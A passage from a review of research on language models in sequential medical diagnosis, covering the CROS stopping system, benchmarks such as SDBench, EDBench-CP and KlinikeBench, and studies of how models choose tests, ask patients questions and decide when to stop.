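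This was a weak test of limits. Chen and colleagues set the limit for wrong choices at zero, which no model could meet, so the multiplier probably climbed to its cap of 6 and stayed there, acting as a fixed price. They had capped it because a growing multiplier made training unstable. The limit also covered missed and needless referrals together, so both had the same price. A separate limit on missed referrals might have produced a very different model.

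### Limiting both the errors and the handovers

In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) present CROS, a system that limits when a diagnostic model can stop, without retraining the model. After each test result, a small separate program estimates how likely the current diagnosis is to be wrong. If the estimate is low enough, CROS accepts the diagnosis. If not, it lets the model run the next test it has proposed. If the estimate is still too high after a maximum number of tests, CROS defers the case to a person.

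CROS must accept a diagnosis for at least 70 percent of patients (the coverage), and at most 25 percent of the diagnoses it accepts may be wrong (the selective error).

Without the limit on coverage, a system could meet the limit on error by deferring almost every patient. Wu and Rus check each limit with a statistical test on 367 patients. A system that diagnosed the 11 easiest patients correctly and deferred the other 356 would pass the test for error, because a system with a true error rate of 25 percent would get all 11 right only about 4 percent of the time. A system that deferred all 367 would have no error rate. A minimum coverage of 70 percent rules out both systems and keeps the share of cases that reach doctors to no more than 30 percent on average.

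Wu and Rus tested CROS on records of emergency department patients with abdominal pain. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, had to choose among nine diagnoses and could request 12 kinds of test.

| Stopping rule | Selective error | Coverage | Tests per patient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rule | 30.8% | 100% | 1.53 | 8.14 |
| The model's own rule, deferring when confidence is low | 23.2% | 77.4% | 1.53 | 10.40 |
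| CROS | 16.9% | 78.8% | 0.68 | 5.57 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison for CROS, since any system can lower its error rate by handing off hard cases. CROS still did better and used fewer tests.

At these rates, CROS would misdiagnose 133 of 1,000 patients and defer 212, while the model's own rule would misdiagnose 308. Doctors would have to misdiagnose more than 175 of the 212 deferred patients for CROS to lead to more errors overall. That seems unlikely, but Wu and Rus did not study what doctors would decide. They charged a flat 10 units for each deferral, less than the 12 they charged for a CT scan. If each deferral cost more than about 22 units, the model's own rule would be cheaper than CROS.

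More testing often made the diagnosis worse. When Wu and Rus forced the model to continue, its error rate was 28.3 percent with no tests, 27.5 percent after one, 35.7 percent after eight and 34.3 percent after all 12. The extra requests brought little information, because at each step the records had no result for 62 to 79 percent of the tests requested. The finding shows that a system can't assume another test will help, and that deferring may be better than continuing even when tests are cheap. With so many results missing, it isn't evidence that tests harm real patients.

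The limits apply only to averages across all patients. Among the patients it diagnosed, CROS was wrong on three of 85 with appendicitis, nine of 18 with diverticulitis, and all ten whose pain had no specific cause. A hospital that cared about one disease would need a separate limit for it and enough patients to test that limit.

Wu and Rus call their results exploratory. The statistical guarantee holds only if nobody has used the test patients' diagnoses while designing the system, and Wu and Rus had already seen those diagnoses in earlier work. The results also depended on how they divided the development data. When they repeated the design with 20 different divisions, the version in the table met both limits in only six. They want a new trial on patients whose records nobody has opened, with every threshold fixed in advance and no substitute rule if the chosen one fails.

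## How models behave when questions and tests have a price

A program such as CROS can overrule a model that stops at the wrong moment. Several benchmarks measure what models do without such a check. They hide most of a patient's record, and the model must request each piece, usually for a price.

### Difficult published cases

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark called SDBench. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. A model or a doctor can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

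A language model called the gatekeeper has the full report and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test that the report doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied that such results were unavailable, but players could then infer which tests weren't in the report, and this discouraged reasonable alternative lines of investigation. A second language model, the judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

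Test prices come from one large US health system. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the player orders a test.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
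| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of prompts that makes one model, here o3, play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without these prompts, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

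The saving doesn't show how o3 responds to prices, because when o3 worked alone, its prompt didn't mention cost. The prompt instructed it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. Some of the panel's advantage may come from instructing the model to economize.

By the table's figures, if the reward is the value of a correct diagnosis minus the bill, the budgeted panel scores best when a correct diagnosis is worth less than about $85,500. Above that, the more accurate but more expensive combined panels score best. The single panel without a budget is never the best choice. It diagnosed only about six more of the 304 cases correctly than the budgeted panel did, a difference that chance could explain.

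The choice of cases limits what SDBench results can show about ordinary medicine. Doctors publish such cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients turned out to be healthy or to have a harmless complaint. A player who always suspects a serious disease is therefore never wrong to do so. In general practice, the same habit would lead to many needless tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms.

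The physicians also worked under unusual conditions. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, but SDBench has no option to refer. They couldn't use search engines, because the published cases are online, and they had no colleagues to consult. Their 20 percent accuracy is a fair measure of what a generalist can do alone from memory, but a poor guide to the care a patient would get from a health system.

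*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) later compared models with physicians on more ordinary cases, from primary care. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for the quality of the diagnostic workup, OpenAI's GPT scored 80.5 and the physicians scored 66.9. So the models' lead doesn't depend entirely on rare diseases, although these ratings don't measure what the tests would have cost.

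### Real visits for chest pain

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDBench-CP, a benchmark built from the records of 9,302 emergency department visits for chest pain at one Boston hospital, all of which led to admission. The model starts with the triage record and the patient's history, which a language model has rewritten to remove anything the doctors learned later. It can examine the patient for free. An ECG costs $15, a blood draw $45 and a CT scan of the chest arteries $281, at US Medicare rates. The model sees the running total and has to give a diagnosis within 20 steps. A language model grades the answer against the hospital's discharge diagnosis, again from 1 to 5.

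Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. In 139 of these, the patient had a time-critical condition such as a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or a tear in the aorta. The table shows five of the ten models. A miss is a score of 1 or 2 on a time-critical case.

| Model | Average score | Median cost | Time-critical cases missed | Orders that returned nothing |
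|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | $420 | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | $341 | 35.3% | 27.3% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% | 33.2% |

Qwen3.8-27B had the best score and the lowest cost, but it was right on only about half of the visits. It usually ordered a CT scan only for patients with a suspected clot. Most of the other models had median costs close to $341 whatever was wrong with the patient. That is the price of an ECG, a blood draw and a CT scan, so they seem to have ordered much the same tests for nearly everyone.

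Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score but missed 42 of the 139 time-critical cases, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 34. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B spent about $240 more per patient on average, or roughly $12,000 for each miss avoided. The eight-case difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, most people would think it worth the money. Qwen3.8-27B would still score higher under a reward that counted only correct diagnoses and costs.

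To separate choosing tests from interpreting them, Wu and colleagues ran each model twice more on the same patients. In one run it saw only the opening information and had to answer at once. In the other it received the whole record. The share of the available benefit that a model captured when it chose its own tests is

(score when choosing tests − score with no tests) / (score with the whole record − score with no tests)

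If a model scores 2 with no tests, 4 with the whole record and 3 when it chooses its own tests, it has captured half of the gain available from the evidence. Qwen3.8-27B captured 74 percent of that gain. Gemma-4-31B captured 27 percent, although it spent 98 percent of what it would cost to order every test in the record once. With the whole record, Gemma did about as well as the best models, so its main weakness was choosing tests.

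These results don't cover the leading closed models, since Wu and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own machines. The accuracy figures are also somewhat uncertain. On one set of 400 answers, a physician marked 58.5 percent as correct, while two versions of the automatic grader marked 46.0 and 54.8 percent as correct. The share of time-critical cases missed is a more dependable measure, because the three gradings differed on it by only about two percentage points.

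Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, also worked through the cases. They were right 36.8 percent of the time at a median cost of $613, while Qwen3.8-27B was right on 57.0 percent of the same visits for $105. This is weak evidence that the model is better than doctors. The physicians read machine translations in unfamiliar software, and they work where scans are cheap and quick to get, so their usual practice looked expensive at US prices. Wu and colleagues discarded 70 of the physicians' 377 answers because the physician had taken fewer than two actions or less than 30 seconds, and 55 of these came from one person. The physicians also differed greatly. One missed half of the time-critical cases, while another missed six of 23, compared with ten of the same 23 for the model.

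### What an unavailable result should cost

When a model in EDBench-CP orders a test that the hospital never performed, it pays the full price and gets no result. This is reasonable if the order was foolish, but the simulator charges the same for a test that may have been sensible, such as a second troponin test. Wu and Rus also charge for missing results in their abdominal-pain records, and caution that these records can't show what would have happened if doctors had ordered different tests.

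The distortion can be large. In the running example, a test costs 0.1 and is worth 0.63 to a patient with a 10 percent chance of disease. Suppose only one record in eight contains the result. Ordering the test then earns about 0.08 on average, less than it costs, so a system trained on these records would learn to skip a test worth six times its price to a real patient. The system could earn more by learning to predict which tests the doctors had ordered, but then it would also learn to skip tests they should have ordered but didn't.

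Charging for tests with no recorded result changed the cost rankings in EDBench-CP. Depending on the model, between 32 and 84 percent of spending went to orders that returned nothing. Hulu-Med-30A3 was the worst, often reordering the same missing CT scan until it ran out of steps, even though the simulator had reported that no result existed. Without charges for orders that returned nothing, its median cost falls from $422 to $120, and it moves from ninth cheapest to third. Llama-4-Scout, which mostly ordered tests that were in the record, moves from third cheapest to most expensive. The original cost column therefore reflects both how much testing a model tends to order and how closely its orders match the tests the hospital ran.

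Without the charge, however, a model could order everything to find out what the record contains. A scan in the record is a clue, because it suggests that the doctors suspected something. SDBench avoids this by inventing results the record lacks, but the gatekeeper that invents them knows the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that gave the diagnosis away. Even so, invented results may fit the disease more neatly than real ones would.

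*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests a better way to grade questions and requests. A suitable one earns credit even if the patient or simulator can't answer it, and the grader records separately whether an answer came. In training, a developer could deduct from the reward for the first sensible order, fill in the result where possible, and add a penalty only for repeats.

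Simulators can also make inquiry too cheap. In EDBench-CP, an order for any one blood test returns every result from that blood draw. In one case, Qwen3.8-27B ordered a troponin test to look for a heart attack. The troponin was normal, but the same order returned a high D-dimer, a possible sign of clotting, and the model went on to find clots in both lungs. A real doctor would have had to think of ordering the D-dimer test. SDBench, by contrast, can make questions too expensive. Once a player has ordered a test, asking the patient another question costs another $300, although the tenth question in a row is free.

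### Asking patients for what they left out

People rarely give a chatbot everything it needs. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real conversations, describes a user who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) gives the example of someone who reports vomiting and suggests food poisoning as the cause. ChatGPT immediately gives a long answer that treats this as an ordinary stomach upset, without asking about diabetes, pregnancy, recent surgery or anything else that could change the advice.

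*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), on which Kriz and colleagues tested their model, was an early test of this. It is built from medical exam questions. The model starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can question GPT-3.5, which plays the patient and answers from the full case. There is no penalty for asking questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the larger of two question sets.

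| Model | All facts given | Opening facts, no questions | Allowed to ask | Allowed to ask, with a confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.7 | 54.5 | 55.4 | 66.1 |

Letting these models ask questions made two of them perform worse and barely helped the third. In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves and had trouble using the replies. Removing GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as an ordinary paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The confidence check, which made the model explain and rate its confidence before deciding whether to ask, helped all three models.

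These models are now old. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has a section on the same skill, called context-seeking. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this section checks whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. HealthBench grades one reply per conversation, so a good question earns credit whether or not the user would answer it, and the test deducts no points for asking.

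Newer models seem better at asking for needed context. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's evaluation of its own product, physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for it less often than older models did, and less often than other physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. But newer models don't always score higher overall. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers the mental health conversations in HealthBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620.

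*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on leading models. Clinicians wrote 333 cases and listed the topics a model must ask about and the actions it must take, such as ordering tests. A language model plays the patient. The model being tested has 32 turns, with no penalty for using them.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Required topics asked about | All required actions taken | Passed everything |
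|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 76.5% | 53.8% | 18.9% |

The last two columns make the models' behaviour look worse than it was. A typical case has five required actions, and a model that completed each one 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete all five in only 44 percent of cases. Some required actions, such as referrals, aren't inquiry. If a model reaches the right diagnosis without a required test, the test may not have been worth ordering for that patient. The stronger finding is that the leading models now ask about most of what clinicians consider essential, at least when asking is free. Removing the turn limit on a subset of 50 cases raised the pass rate by only four to eight percentage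 points, so the limit wasn't the main obstacle.

Unlike simulated patients, real people may not keep answering a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 163 people who brought their own health questions to Google chatbots. An ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no questions in 90 percent of its first replies. In a small interview study, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In another, where the chatbot placed its questions inside long answers, only one person in ten responded to them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

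In the largest study, 130 people tried both the ordinary chatbot and one that Google had trained to ask questions. They found the second more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for using either in future. The second chatbot also displayed its questions and answers in separate columns, which may account for some of the difference. Participants had agreed to spend at least three minutes on each conversation, so the study probably understates how many people would give up. The study measured satisfaction rather than health, but it suggests that many people find a few relevant questions only a small burden, and that the burden depends heavily on how the chatbot presents them.

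Outside medicine, PACIFIC's financial questions gave a similar picture to MediQ, since a model trained only on its final answers rarely asked for clarification.

### Knowing the disease but stopping at the wrong time

A model that misses a diagnosis may lack medical knowledge, or it may have stopped before it had enough evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) isolated the decision to stop in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. They split each of 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings and showed the model one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for the next or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had already agreed on the point in each case at which the findings ruled out all but one diagnosis.

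Waiting carried no penalty, yet all nine models often answered too early. Qwen3-8B did so in 99 percent of cases. Some larger models also kept waiting when they had enough evidence. Reasoning before each decision made performance worse. Turning it on raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers from 37 to 94 percent and lowered its accuracy from 73 to 37 percent. Ding and colleagues found that reasoning helped a model apply a stopping rule, but their model was given the probabilities in its prompt, while the nine models here had to supply their own.

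When Feng and colleagues blocked models from answering until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on the cases they had answered early rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. The models faced no penalty for further inquiry, so a penalty cannot explain the early answers.

The chest-pain records in EDBench-CP allow a rougher division of failures by cause. In 45 percent of the cases that models failed, the same model also failed when it had the whole record. Those failures reflect poor interpretation, missing knowledge or a record that doesn't contain the answer. In the other 55 percent, the model did better when it had evidence it could have ordered but didn't. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since a model's answers can vary between runs, but it seems likely that poor choices about which evidence to seek caused a large share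 of the failures.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, go further and call information-seeking the primary limitation. They gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases in three rounds. Models obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, which held genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). That doesn't prove that asking more would have helped, because a more knowledgeable model may both ask more and interpret the answers better. In EDBench-CP, by contrast, Lingshu-32B looked at 75 percent of the kinds of evidence available and had the lowest score, while Qwen3.8-27B looked at 52 percent and had the highest. Rewarding models for the amount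 of information they gather might therefore help with the cancer cases but waste money on the chest-pain cases.

Models can also test too much and too little on the same kind of patient, as the doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's hospital did. In EDBench-CP, models paid repeatedly for scans that didn't exist. But when they missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of the three available troponin results. And once a normal troponin seemed to rule out a heart attack, they often didn't order the CT scan that would have shown a clot or a torn aorta. As with the doctors, a higher price alone can't correct both mistakes.

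One patient on dialysis had a troponin level 39 times the upper limit of normal. Qwen3.8-27B attributed this to kidney disease, which can raise troponin for long periods, and noted that a further rise would settle the question. It then diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart without ordering the second test, which would have cost $45. Given the whole record, the same model correctly diagnosed a heart attack.
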